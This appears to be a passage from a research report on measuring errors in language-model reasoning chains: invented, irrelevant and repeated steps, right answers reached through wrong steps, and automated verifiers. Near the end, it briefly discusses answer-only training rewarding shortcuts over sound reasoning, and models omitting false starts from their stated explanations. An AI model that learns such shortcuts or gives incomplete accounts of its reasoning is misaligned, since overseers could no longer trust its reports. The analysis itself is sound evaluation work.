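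In the third, e-SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, a woman in a wheelchair follows a toddler, and the second sentence calls her his grandmother. The answer is "neither", because she may not be his grandmother. Explanations for e-SNLI often rely on common sense that can't be checked against the text, so Ye and Durrett labelled only their consistency.

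InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, gave one explanation that was nonfactual but consistent. An AdvHotpot question asked how many chapters the most famous manga by the artist Yōko Shōji has. InstructGPT correctly named *Seito Shokun!*, then wrote that it has 64 chapters and answered 64. The explanation is nonfactual because the text gives the manga's length as 24 volumes, and the 64 comes from a misleading paragraph about something else. It is consistent because the answer follows from it.

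Another question was who was older, George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson. InstructGPT wrote that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, as the text states, but then answered "George Atzerodt". The explanation is factually correct but inconsistent with the answer.

The table gives the percentage of right answers, factual explanations and consistent explanations. "Original GPT-3" is the 2020 model, and OPT is a Meta model of about the same size.

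| Model | Dataset | Order | Right answers | Factual | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | SYNTH | Explanation first | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| InstructGPT | SYNTH | Answer first | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| InstructGPT | AdvHotpot | Explanation first | 62.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 |
| InstructGPT | AdvHotpot | Answer first | 54.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 |
| InstructGPT | e-SNLI | Answer first | 62.0 | — | 98.8 |
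| OPT | SYNTH | Explanation first | 30.0 | 77.2 | 47.2 |
| Original GPT-3 | SYNTH | Explanation first | 46.8 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | SYNTH | Explanation first | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | SYNTH | Answer first | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 |

When InstructGPT explained before answering, it wrote nonfactual explanations for about a fifth of the AdvHotpot questions, even though the prompt contained all the facts. If each explanation made two claims and they failed independently, this rate per explanation would mean that about 11% of the claims were wrong.

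Ye and Durrett made AdvHotpot hard by choosing equal numbers of questions that InstructGPT had answered correctly and incorrectly, so these rates don't show how often the model invents things on ordinary questions. With 250 explanations in each row, the percentages are also uncertain by up to about six points either way.

Ye and Durrett conclude that models tend to write explanations that are consistent but less likely to be factual. This holds for both AdvHotpot rows and for all the answer-first rows that have both labels. But on SYNTH, when the explanation came first, three of the four models wrote factual explanations more often than consistent ones. The gap was largest for OPT, whose explanations were factual 77.2% of the time and consistent 47.2% of the time. It usually copied two true statements from the text, but they often didn't lead to its answer.

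Much of this probably comes from the order of answer and explanation, since a model that answers first tends to justify its answer. On SYNTH, having InstructGPT answer first raised the share of consistent explanations from 64.8% to 95.2% but lowered the share of factual ones from 72.8% to 51.6%. An explanation written after the answer can therefore look more convincing while containing more invented facts.

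### Long chains from reasoning models

The chains in REVEAL average 3.4 steps. Reasoning models write far longer ones, and recent counts mostly measure how much of that length is useful.

In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) split reasoning chains into steps and gave each step one of three labels. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote the chains for AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. A new step began wherever the model wrote a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Alternatively", and at some paragraph breaks.

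| Label | Meaning | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Adds something specific to the problem that directly supports the final answer | 1,178 | 27.1% |
| Irrelevant | Adds nothing meaningful for solving the problem or checking the answer | 1,050 | 24.1% |
| Repetitive | Has the same content as a later step that puts it more completely or decisively | 2,127 | 48.8% |

By this count, almost three quarters of the steps added nothing that wasn't already in the rest of the chain. Agreement was good, at 0.76 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. But the three students were checking existing labels on a sample of the steps. People who see a proposed label are more likely to agree with it, and so with each other, than people who label without one, as REVEAL's annotators did.

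None of the three labels depends on whether a step is true. A false step that directly supports a wrong answer fits the definition of "informative", so the table can't show how many steps Qwen3-8B invented.

When the model makes the same point twice, Fang and colleagues keep the later version and label the earlier one repetitive. They wanted to detect wrong final answers and found that the later versions contained more useful information for doing so. However, the step labeled repetitive may still be where the model worked the point out.

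*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) uses the opposite convention. It looks for the step at which the model has settled the problem and counts every later step as redundant. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 worked out where log *x*² is defined. Its first step established that the expression is defined for every *x* except 0. In the next 85 steps, it derived the result again in several ways, considered which base the logarithm had and whether the problem meant something else, and returned to its original answer. The redundancy is 85/86, or 98.84%. Under Fang and colleagues' rule, the first step would probably count as repetitive.

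The share of reasoning counted as useful also depends on the unit being judged. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), people judged whole sections of a chain and found 73% of the reasoning useful on average, with a low of 70% for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model. Fang and colleagues found 73% of the steps irrelevant or repetitive. The models and problems differ, but a section with one useful idea and three restatements of it can be judged useful as a whole, while a count of its steps would label most of them repetitive.

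Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, normally treat each paragraph as a step. When they split 100 chains into sentences instead, they got about 1.63 times as many steps.

Irrelevant steps are harder to identify in hard problems, because a failed attempt can look useless afterwards even if the model had to rule it out. For this reason, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, avoided hard problems when they had three large models label steps as redundant or necessary. They used 300 questions that a small reasoning model nearly always got right, and kept only the steps on which all three labellers agreed. Even on these questions, agreement before filtering was only moderate, with an alpha of 0.59 for one model's chains and 0.64 for another's. AIME problems are much harder for a model of Qwen3-8B's size, so some of the 1,050 steps labelled irrelevant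 may be reasonable attempts that failed.

To test whether steps were necessary, Chen and colleagues replaced single steps in chains for ten questions with incompatible ones. They then had the model continue from there and checked whether it still reached the right answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the steps' average necessity score was 0.41 before the researchers pruned the chains and 0.88 afterward. Ten questions are too few to establish a general rate, but the result also suggests that long chains contain many steps the answer doesn't need.

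### Why the old and new counts don't compare

Comparing REVEAL's 1.4% of irrelevant steps with the 24.1% from Qwen3-8B does not establish that reasoning models write far more irrelevant steps, though they may.

The two studies differ most in their definitions. REVEAL counts a step as relevant if it might help, while Fang and colleagues require a meaningful contribution. REVEAL also has no label for repetition. It would count all four steps in the chain about Texas as relevant, but "Thus, Texas has a bigger population than California" has much the same content as "So the answer is Texas", which states it more decisively. Fang and colleagues could reasonably label the first of these repetitive, which would make a quarter of a very concise chain count as waste.

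The table shows which faults each set of labels covers.

| Fault | Jacovi and colleagues | Ye and Durrett | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant step | Yes, by a lenient standard | No | Yes, by a stricter standard |
| Repeated step | No, counts as relevant | No | Yes |
| Invented step | Yes, if a source contradicts it | Yes, if the given text contradicts it | No |
| Unsupported step | Yes | No separate label | No |
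| Invalid inference | Yes | Only between explanation and answer | No |
| Unit | Sentence | Whole explanation | Stretch of text between cues such as "Wait" |

The tasks also affect the counts differently. The models in REVEAL had six short examples to imitate and usually needed two facts and a conclusion. Qwen3-8B had to search for a method, which produces false starts.

Longer chains make the gap wider. In the work by Fang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 145.0 steps for maths problems, 254.3 for programming problems, and 86.6 for a mixture of questions that require combining facts, including some from MuSiQue. The last figure is about 25 times REVEAL's average on a partly similar kind of question, though the steps are not the same unit. A chain of 86 steps can repeat itself a lot even if it contains no more false claims than a short one. It can also contain a false claim that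 the model later corrects, which REVEAL's rules would still count as a fault.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, uses a scheme that would suit long chains better. It records unsupported premises and invalid inferences separately, as REVEAL does, and adds a label for later steps that reuse an earlier error. It also records whether the visible steps agree with the answer, which resembles Ye and Durrett's consistency. However, the survey classifies kinds of evidence and doesn't itself give a rate for each fault.

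### Commonsense questions since 2025

A limited search found no counts from 2025 or 2026 of irrelevant or invented steps on commonsense questions. The 2025 count by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues on altered puzzles covers only 50 chains by smaller open models, on questions designed to mislead them.

Chen and colleagues came closest. Their labelled reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 include a commonsense set, in which people labelled 254 steps and a model labelled 7,710. But their 17 labels describe what a step does, such as proposing a hypothesis or checking earlier work, not whether it is true or relevant. They also left the commonsense set out of their main analysis, which compares right and wrong answers, because DeepSeek-R1 got almost every question right. The set could still be used to count invented steps, since a chain can contain false steps and end with the right answer.

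The time labelling takes is probably part of the reason for the gap. In REVEAL, five people labelled each step, and labelling a step took five to ten minutes. If that is the time per person, a chain of 3.4 steps takes between one and a half and three hours of work. At the same rate, one of Qwen3-8B's 86-step chains would take between 36 and 72 hours.

It would take less time to draw one random step from each of 400 chains and show annotators the steps before it. This would estimate the share of invented steps to within about five percentage points and take 170 to 330 hours. If the chains answered StrategyQA and Sports Understanding questions, and the annotators followed REVEAL's rules with an added label for repetition, the result would be the first that could be fairly compared with the old counts.

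## Right answers reached through wrong steps

Wrong steps can end in a right answer in at least four ways. The model may guess correctly among a few options, make errors that cancel out, or give an answer it would have given without any steps. The scoring software may also misread what the model wrote. An ordinary benchmark score counts all of these as successes.

### How it happens

Lucky guesses are most likely when there are few options. One CommonsenseQA question asks what is likely to satisfy someone's curiosity. Kojima and colleagues report that GPT-3's output gave a reason for each of the five options and ended with the answer "A, B, C, D, or E". The software took the first capital letter as the answer, and A ("hear news") happened to be right.

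A chain can reach the right answer when one mistake undoes another. In a GSM8K problem, Grandma Jones cuts 5 apple pies into 8 pieces each, and 14 pieces remain after the guests have eaten. The question is how many pieces the guests took. In a chain published by Wei and colleagues, LaMDA wrote that the guests ate 14 pieces and that 40 - 14 = 26 pieces were left. It swapped the number eaten with the number left, but its final answer of 26 is correct.

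Wrong steps can lead to a right answer especially easily when there are only two possible answers. In one coin question, GPT-3 correctly worked out that the coin was heads up after two people had flipped it. The next person, Fidel, didn't flip it, but GPT-3 wrote that the coin "remains tails up". This slip reversed the final answer, and a second one would have corrected it. Suppose a model has to track four people and makes such a slip 10% of the time for each. It will make no slips 65.6% of the time, but it will answer correctly 70.5% of the time. About 7% of its right answers would come from chains with two or four slips.

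A model may also be able to answer correctly without writing any steps, as GPT-3 did on 68.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions. When asked to write steps for a question about what is necessary for getting in shape, it listed exercise, a healthy diet and enough sleep, then answered "B, C, and D" (exercise, muscle tone and sweat). The software accepted this because B came first. GPT-3 had also chosen B without steps, so the muddled steps may have contributed nothing, but testing this would require changing them and checking whether the answer changed.

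The clearest cases of misreading occurred when Kojima and colleagues replaced "Let's think step by step" with nonsense. In one problem, Megan has 11 pieces of candy from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and eats 8 a day, so the candy lasts 2 days. After the word "Abrakadabra!", GPT-3 wrote only that the candy would last 2.75 days. Given a second prompt for the answer in numerals, GPT-3 gave 2, and the software marked it correct. After "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby", GPT-3 first wrote 2.2 days, then again gave 2 and was marked correct.

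The published search pattern keeps decimals, so GPT-3 itself, not the software, must have changed 2.75 to 2 in the second run. This wasn't normal rounding, which would give 3. The question was still in the prompt, so the model may have answered it again from scratch. An extraction step that uses a language model can therefore change the answer it is supposed to extract.

GPT-3 sometimes reached right answers by accident after the nonsense prompt "Abrakadabra!", but the prompt didn't improve its accuracy. It solved 15.5% of MultiArith problems with that prompt, compared with 17.7% when given only the question and 78.7% when told to think step by step.

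A model can also lose points by misreading a problem. In one problem, Luke has 27 dollars and spends 3 a week. Given worked examples, GPT-3 assumed four weeks in a month and answered that the money would last 2.25 months. That equals the expected 9 weeks, but it was counted as wrong.

In another problem, Megan bakes 68 cupcakes, her brother eats 32, and she packs the rest in packages of six. OPT divided 68 by 6 "to get 17" and 17 by 32 "to get 6". Both divisions are wrong, but 6 packages is the right answer. The extraction run then produced no number, so OPT got no credit for the answer.

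### Checking the chains by hand

Wei and colleagues read 50 random chains of thought in which LaMDA had answered a GSM8K problem correctly, to find out how often the reasoning was wrong. Kojima and colleagues did the same for GPT-3 on two other datasets. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated for this report, and they cover only the uncertainty from the small samples.

| Questions | Model | Prompt | Faulty chains among 50 right answers | Range |
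|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LaMDA | Examples with steps | 2 | 1–13% |
| MultiArith | GPT-3 | Examples with steps | 1 | 0.4–10% |
| MultiArith | GPT-3 | Instruction only | 3 | 2–16% |
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-3 | Instruction only | 11 | 13–35% |

The first count is slightly uncertain. Wei and colleagues report two answers that were correct by coincidence in their main text, but only one in their appendix. In the appendix they also mention seven imperfect chains and list five with minor faults, which leaves two, so the main text is probably right.

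The paper's example of a coincidentally correct chain is about 36 penguins. A third of them go swimming and another third go into a cave to eat, and the task is to find how many are still sunbathing. LaMDA calculated that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, then answered 12. It never subtracted the two groups from 36, but the answer is right because the remaining third is also 12.

Wei and colleagues were fairly lenient about minor faults. They accepted the chain about the pies and one containing the equation 60 - 1/3 = 40, where 1/3 stands for a third of 60. Four of the five chains with minor faults include a statement that is false as written. With the two chains that reached the right answer by coincidence, that makes 6 faulty chains out of 50, or 12%.

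The CommonsenseQA figure of 22% needs even more care. Most of the faulty chains failed to settle on one option, and the first option named happened to be right. That is a real failure, but it is different from inventing facts. For one of these chains, the question was what kind of friends a man with a fear of illness would avoid. GPT-3 gave sensible reasons for avoiding hospitals, doctors' offices, elderly people and graveyards, then abruptly chose "sick person". There is little wrong with the steps before that choice.

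Kojima and colleagues also accepted some weak chains. GPT-3 wrote that a pond is likely to be near trees "because trees need water to survive", and concluded that a pond surrounded by trees is probably in a forest. The need for water explains why trees grow near ponds, not why ponds form near trees. A stricter reader could easily classify several chains differently.

Both groups also read chains that led to wrong answers. Of 50 wrong GSM8K answers by LaMDA, 46% came from chains that were almost right: 8% contained only a calculation error, 16% had a wrong number in an otherwise correct equation, and 22% lacked one step. The other 54% had major errors. One chain with a missing step was for a problem in which Kelian must read two recipes, one with 20 instructions and the other with twice as many. LaMDA correctly calculated 40 instructions for the second recipe but gave 40 as the answer, without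 adding the first recipe's 20. The penguin chain has the same fault, but its numbers happened to give the right answer.

A model can also reach the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. In a MultiArith problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel. GPT-3 correctly worked out that the ride cost 81 dollars, but then subtracted this from the 117 dollars he had spent on tickets and answered 36.

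### How much luck to expect

A short calculation shows why CommonsenseQA has more lucky answers than arithmetic. Call a chain sound if all its facts are true and all its inferences are valid. Suppose that a share *p* of chains is sound, that sound chains always lead to the right answer, and that unsound chains do so with probability *g*. The share of all answers that are right is then *p* + (1 - *p*)*g*, and the unsound share of those right answers is:

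(1 - *p*)*g* / (*p* + (1 - *p*)*g*)

A blind guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so *g* = 0.5. If 80% of chains are sound, the unsound ones produce right answers to 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all questions. Right answers then total 90%, and one ninth of them, or 11%, are lucky. The table gives this share for other illustrative values.

| Sound chains | Yes or no (*g* = 0.5) | Five options (*g* = 0.2) | Open answer (*g* = 0.02) |
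|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 2% |
| 20% | 67% | 44% | 7% |

The share of right answers that come from unsound chains rises quickly as the questions get harder for the model. LaMDA solved only 14.3% of GSM8K problems. If 2 in 50 of its right answers (4%) were lucky and all its wrong answers came from unsound chains, an unsound chain had only about a 0.7% chance of reaching the right number. The lucky share was still 4% because most of the model's chains were unsound. If 80% of its chains had been sound and that chance had stayed the same, the share would have been about 0.2%.

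The formula can also be compared with the CommonsenseQA count. GPT-3 got 35.4% of those questions wrong when it wrote steps. If every unsound chain ended in a random choice among five options, there would be one lucky answer for every four wrong ones, and about 14% of the right answers would be lucky. The hand count was 22%, with a range starting at 13%. Random guessing could therefore barely explain the hand count, and a somewhat higher *g* fits better.

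That wouldn't be surprising, because wrong steps are rarely random. In the pear example, any density below that of water leads to "it floats", so a model can get the density badly wrong and still reach the expected answer almost every time. If *g* were 0.9 and 80% of chains were sound, 18% of right answers would rest on unsound chains. But on trick questions, such as the changed riddle about the lions, *g* may be well below chance when false steps support a familiar answer that is now wrong.

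The assumption that sound chains always give the right answer is also false, as InstructGPT's comparison of George Atzerodt and Andrew Johnson shows. But this error affects the result less. If sound chains led to the right answer only 90% of the time, the 11% in the table would become 12%.

The definition of "sound" matters much more. Only about 20% of the chains in REVEAL were correct throughout, but many of the others failed because they included a true fact that couldn't be confirmed in Wikipedia. Treating those chains as guesses, as the table's bottom row does, would greatly exaggerate the amount of luck.

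### Chains that a program can check

Much of this uncertainty comes from people having to judge ordinary English. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) avoided the problem by generating questions from formal logic. A program could then translate each sentence of a model's chain back into logic and check whether it followed. Many questions used invented words, such as "wumpus", so that the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the subject.

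The questions asked whether a statement was true or false, so a model could get half of them right by guessing. Saparov and He therefore judged the proof as well as the answer. They found that GPT-3 models were quite good at single deductions but bad at planning. When several valid deductions were available, the models often chose one that didn't lead towards the conclusion, and they didn't systematically try the alternatives.

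Such a step is valid but irrelevant. A checker that looks only for false statements would miss it, even if the proof went wrong at that step. The method gives unusually clear results, but its questions are much simpler than those in StrategyQA.

### Reasoning models

Longer chains have more room for errors and also more chances to correct them. The closest recent measurement is *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5 and o3, on 1,340 questions about images and videos. On the image questions, fewer than 15% of the chains that led to right answers contained hallucinations, compared with more than 30% of those that led to wrong ones. Hallucinations here include misreading the image and faulty reasoning as well as false facts.

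Errors in perception alone, such as misjudging where an object is in the picture, were only weakly linked to wrong answers, while errors in reasoning were linked much more strongly. Many perception errors probably never affected the conclusion. To take an invented example, a model that misplaces a chair can still correctly count the people in the room.

These figures allow an estimate of *g*. If a model answered 65% of questions correctly, a typical score in this test, at most 9.75% of its chains would contain a recorded hallucination and end in a right answer, while at least 10.5% would contain one and end in a wrong answer. So fewer than half of the chains with a recorded hallucination would end in a right answer. That is still a large share, given that 505 of the 1,340 questions were open-ended.

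The figures are less precise than they look. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference steps, people revised them, and another model, Qwen3-32B, compared each chain with them. This judge was given only text, not the images. It checked for hallucinations in connection with the key steps on a checklist, so it could miss a false statement elsewhere in the chain. Huang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 300 cases and report only small differences.

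The original reasoning of GPT-5, o3 and the Gemini models was hidden, so Huang and colleagues asked these models to explain their steps in the final response and judged the explanations instead. A model may leave its false starts out of an explanation, so we can't tell from the results how often the hidden reasoning of these four models was wrong.

Mathematical proofs are a different kind of test because graders mark the argument itself. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), experts graded reasoning models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. Some of the same models did very well in competitions that check only a final number.

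That contrast suggests that grading only final answers had missed weak arguments, but the Olympiad problems were also harder, so the contrast doesn't show what share of right answers came from flawed solutions. The low scores were soon out of date. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had earned 35 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also require written proofs.

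### Scoring only the answer

If a test counts only final answers, the question format affects how closely the score reflects a model's reasoning. Under the formula's assumptions, a model whose reasoning chains are sound 80% of the time would score 90% on yes-or-no questions, 84% on questions with five options and 80.4% on open questions, even though its reasoning is equally sound on all three.

The most direct remedy is to ask for an open answer, such as a name or number, instead of offering options. If the options have to stay, the scoring software should reject an answer such as "B, C, and D". It also helps to ask a yes-or-no question in two versions with opposite answers and give credit only if both are right, so that a model that always answers "no" gets no credit. If 80% of chains are sound and the rest end in independent guesses, this lowers the share of correct answers that are lucky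 from 11% to about 6%.

None of this replaces reading the chains, including those that led to right answers. On commonsense questions, a faulty step may well be in an example that passed, where people debugging a prompt are less likely to look. These faults matter less to a user who needs only the answer, as long as the test questions resemble the real ones.

### Training on chains with right answers

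Chains that reach the right answer through wrong steps matter more if they become training data. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and Goodman, 2022) introduced an influential way to train a model on its own reasoning. The model is given a few worked examples and writes steps and answers for many questions. The researchers keep the chains that lead to right answers, train the model on them, and repeat the process with the improved model. This saves people from writing thousands of chains by hand.

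The filter discards a share 1 - *g* of the unsound chains: half for yes-or-no questions, four fifths for questions with five options, and 98% for open answers with *g* = 0.02. For yes-or-no questions, a set of chains that was 80% sound before filtering would be 89% sound afterwards, but a set that was 20% sound would reach only 33%. Zelikman and colleagues warned that questions with a high chance of a lucky answer produce many poor chains.

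STaR also gets chains from questions the model answered wrong. The researchers give the model the correct answer as a hint, ask it to write steps that lead there, and then train it on those steps as if there had been no hint. This lets the model learn from questions it couldn't solve, but it makes the filter much weaker. The model can reach the given answer whatever steps it writes, so *g* is in effect close to 1 for these chains.

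Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer also gives a chain of reasoning that is right by luck the same reward as a sound one. The harm probably depends on whether the errors are systematic. Random slips that lead to a right answer on one question can just as easily lead to a wrong one on the next, so training should do little to reinforce them. But a shortcut that often produces right answers without sound reasoning will keep being rewarded, and the model may learn to use it more.

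## Checking steps automatically

REVEAL's annotators took five to ten minutes to label a step by hand, so anyone who wants to check more than a few chains will probably use a program. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of the resources they need. They test whether answers or steps are right, not whether the steps produced the answer.

| Check | What it needs | Errors it tends to miss |
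|---|---|---|
| Agreement among several answers | More runs of the same model | Errors that recur in every run or don't change the answer |
| Word overlap with a source | The source text and a few dozen questions with known answers | False statements in the source's own words |
| Entailment classifier | The source text and a small trained model | Invalid inferences |
| One verdict on the whole chain | One run of a large model | A single bad step in a plausible chain |
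| A verdict on each step, with retrieved evidence | Searches and many runs of a large model | Irrelevant steps, some invalid inferences, and false facts that the search can't settle |

### Agreement among several answers

The simplest check, called self-consistency, is to run the same prompt several times, with the choice of tokens partly random, and take the most common final answer. The share of runs that agree gives a rough measure of confidence. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated ten responses to each question and treated the result as unreliable if seven or fewer agreed. On 100 precalculus problems, taking the majority answer raised accuracy from 33% to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 63% to 69% for Qwen2.5 7B.

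Voting tends to select the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is right. If each run independently has a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, the majority of 11 runs will be right about 75% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time. On a trick question such as the changed riddle about the lions, more runs could make a wrong answer look more certain.

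Self-consistency also ignores the steps, so it can't catch false facts that lead to the expected answer, such as the pear's density.

Software can compare individual statements across runs instead. Wen and colleagues tested one such method, Graph Uncertainty, on short biographies of celebrities written by three models. It rated a random false claim more suspicious than a random true one 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, and did better than every other method they tried.

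The same method, Graph Uncertainty, was poor at finding the first wrong step in a chain of maths or logic. Wen and colleagues collected sets of 300 responses that contained a wrong step, and used the method to flag the most suspicious tenth of the steps in each response. The flagged steps included the first wrong step in only 15% to 31% of responses. The method also flags steps that come after a mistake, which makes the original mistake hard to find.

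Their own method did better on this task, at 34% to 45%. It makes tiny changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model, and measures how much less probable each written token becomes. In one puzzle, players swap positions on a football team, and Llama wrote that Claire was now left midfielder when she should have been right midfielder. After a tiny random change, the probability of "left" fell from 77.3% to 69.6%. The probability of "At", the first word of a later sentence, started low because "After" or "Now" would have worked just as well, but it barely moved (25.2% to 24.8%).

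This check added only 0.28 seconds to responses that took 12.79 seconds to generate. However, it needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't provide for closed models, and it did badly on the biographies. It can also miss errors the model makes confidently. Qwen concluded that a tractor was the second newest vehicle after establishing that it was the second oldest, and several harmless words got higher scores than the mistake.

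A check that takes little compute can at least reduce the number of steps sent to one that takes more. For the precalculus problems on which Llama's runs disagreed, Wen and colleagues sent the most suspicious tenth of the steps to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, and had Llama revise its solution using the comments. Accuracy rose from 43% to 51%. Choosing the same share of steps by ordinary token probability brought no gain over voting, but when they sent a fifth of the steps, both ways of choosing reached 54%.

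### Word overlap with the source

A program can check an explanation against the prompt if the prompt contains the relevant facts. Ye and Durrett found that InstructGPT's nonfactual explanations usually came with wrong answers. On AdvHotpot, guessing that an answer was right only when its explanation was factual would have been correct 80.0% of the time, compared with 62.0% for guessing that every answer was right.

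A program could check whether explanations for SYNTH were factual, so Ye and Durrett had InstructGPT answer first and then explain. They went through its five most probable answers until they found one with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

Real explanations rarely match the text exactly, so for AdvHotpot they counted shared words. The score of a sentence *E* is

*V*(*E*) = max over *P* of |*E* ∩ *P*| / |*E*|

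where *P* is one of the paragraphs in the prompt. In words, it is the largest share of the sentence's tokens that appear in any single paragraph. An explanation gets the score of its worst sentence, since one invented sentence is enough to make it nonfactual.

Ye and Durrett then trained a calibrator, a small model that adjusts the confidence in an answer:

*p̂* = softmax(*W*[*p*; *v*] + *b*)

Here *p* is the probability or probabilities the language model gave its possible answers, *v* is the overlap score, and *W* and *b* are numbers learned from a few dozen questions with known answers. Softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

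On AdvHotpot, the calibrator changes the confidence ranking of the answers but not the answers themselves. Ye and Durrett measured its effect by having the system answer only the questions with the highest confidence, varying the share answered, and averaging the accuracy across those shares. The calibrator raised this average from 64.4 to 68.8 with 64 labelled questions.

On e-SNLI, the calibrator can change the answer as well. With 128 labelled questions, it raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. A calibrator that used only the model's probabilities reached 65.4%, so the overlap score accounts for about a third of the gain. With 32 labelled questions, the overlap score added nothing.

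Ye and Durrett call word overlap a weak signal, and the manga example shows why. According to one sentence in the source, the individual chapters of *Seito Shokun!* were published in 24 "tankōbon" (volumes). "Seito Shokun has 64 chapters" shares three of its five words with that sentence. So does the true statement "Seito Shokun has 24 volumes", because the source uses "tankōbon" instead of "volumes".

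### Why accuracy misleads

Most steps pass most checks, so a useless verifier can have high accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 steps are good and 10 are bad. A verifier that passes every step is 90% accurate but catches none of the bad ones. A second verifier that catches 6 of the bad steps but also flags 9 good ones has a slightly lower accuracy of 87%.

Macro-F1 corrects for this. For each class, precision is the share of the judge's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the class that the judge finds. F1 combines them as

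F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, however rare some of them are. For bad steps, the second judge has a precision of 6/15, or 40%, and a recall of 6/10, or 60%, which gives an F1 of 48%.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1, bad steps | F1, good steps | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every step | 90% | 0 | 94.7 | 47.4 |
| Catches 6 bad steps, flags 9 good ones | 87% | 48.0 | 92.6 | 70.3 |

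In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to detect hallucinated steps from a model's internal state. On chains from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, it was 92.7% accurate, but its F1 was only 67.3. About 13.7% of the steps in these chains were hallucinated, so a classifier that flagged no steps would be 86.3% accurate. If the test steps had the same mix, the two scores imply that the trained classifier caught only slightly more than half of the hallucinated steps.

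On chains from Llama 3.1 8B, the checker's recall was lowest in the first third of the chain, where a warning would be most useful. It was about 33% there and more than 80% in the last third.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier estimates whether one piece of text follows from another, so it can check a factual step against a paragraph of evidence. Jacovi and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter classifier based on Google's T5 model, along with four larger language models that each saw up to eight solved examples of the task. The table gives macro-F1 on the REVEAL labels, and the last row is the score for always giving the most common label.

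| Verifier | Does the paragraph support the step? | Supported, contradicted or neither? | Does the step follow from earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |
| Always the most common label | 43.2 | 27.5 | 44.4 |

The classifier was the best at recognising support, ahead of the much larger PaLM-2-L, but at judging inferences it was little better than always giving the same answer. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that its training data, which consisted largely of simple factual claims, didn't prepare it for longer arguments.

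The second column matters most for finding invented steps, because an unsupported step may well be true. A checker that is good only at the first task will flag many true steps along with the false ones. No verifier scored much above 70 on the second task.

The language models had the opposite problem with inferences, which they tended to call valid. Their F1 on invalid inferences ranged from 32.2 for GPT-3 to 64.9 for PaLM-2-L. Every model labelled practically every step relevant, so none could detect irrelevant ones. Since 98.6% of REVEAL's steps are relevant, this label is almost always right, and the few dozen irrelevant steps are too few for a good test.

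### One verdict or many

Jacovi and colleagues tried two ways of using a language model as a judge. The easier one is to give the model the question, the chain and the evidence, and ask for a single verdict. The other is to check each step separately and reject the chain if any step fails.

| Judge | One verdict on the chain | Verdict built from the steps |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-L | 61.9 | 76.4 |
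| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| Flan-PaLM | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | 41.5 | 54.4 |

About 80% of the chains were incorrect by REVEAL's strict standard, so a judge that rejected every chain would score 44.4. Three of the four models scored lower than that when they gave a single verdict on each chain, but all four scored higher when they judged the steps separately, mainly because they recognised many more of the faulty chains.

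The prompt's wording may explain some of the gap. The single-verdict prompt ended with "The answer is:", followed by "Correct" or "Incorrect", which a model could easily take as a question about the final answer. A model that read it this way would pass a chain with a right answer and one unsupported fact. The solved examples showed the intended standard, but they may not have been enough to prevent this misreading.

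Judging step by step takes many more decisions. For the four-step chain about Texas and California, REVEAL's procedure takes up to 16 instead of one: eight about relevance and type, six comparisons with paragraphs and two checks of inferences. The models were also unreliable at telling factual steps from inferential ones, with a best macro-F1 of 64.1, so some steps would get the wrong kind of check.

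Jacovi and colleagues gave every verifier the paragraphs that the human annotators had used. Verifiers would probably score lower in ordinary use, where they may have to find the evidence themselves and can fail at that too. But all the models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may be much better judges.

### Benchmarks of step errors

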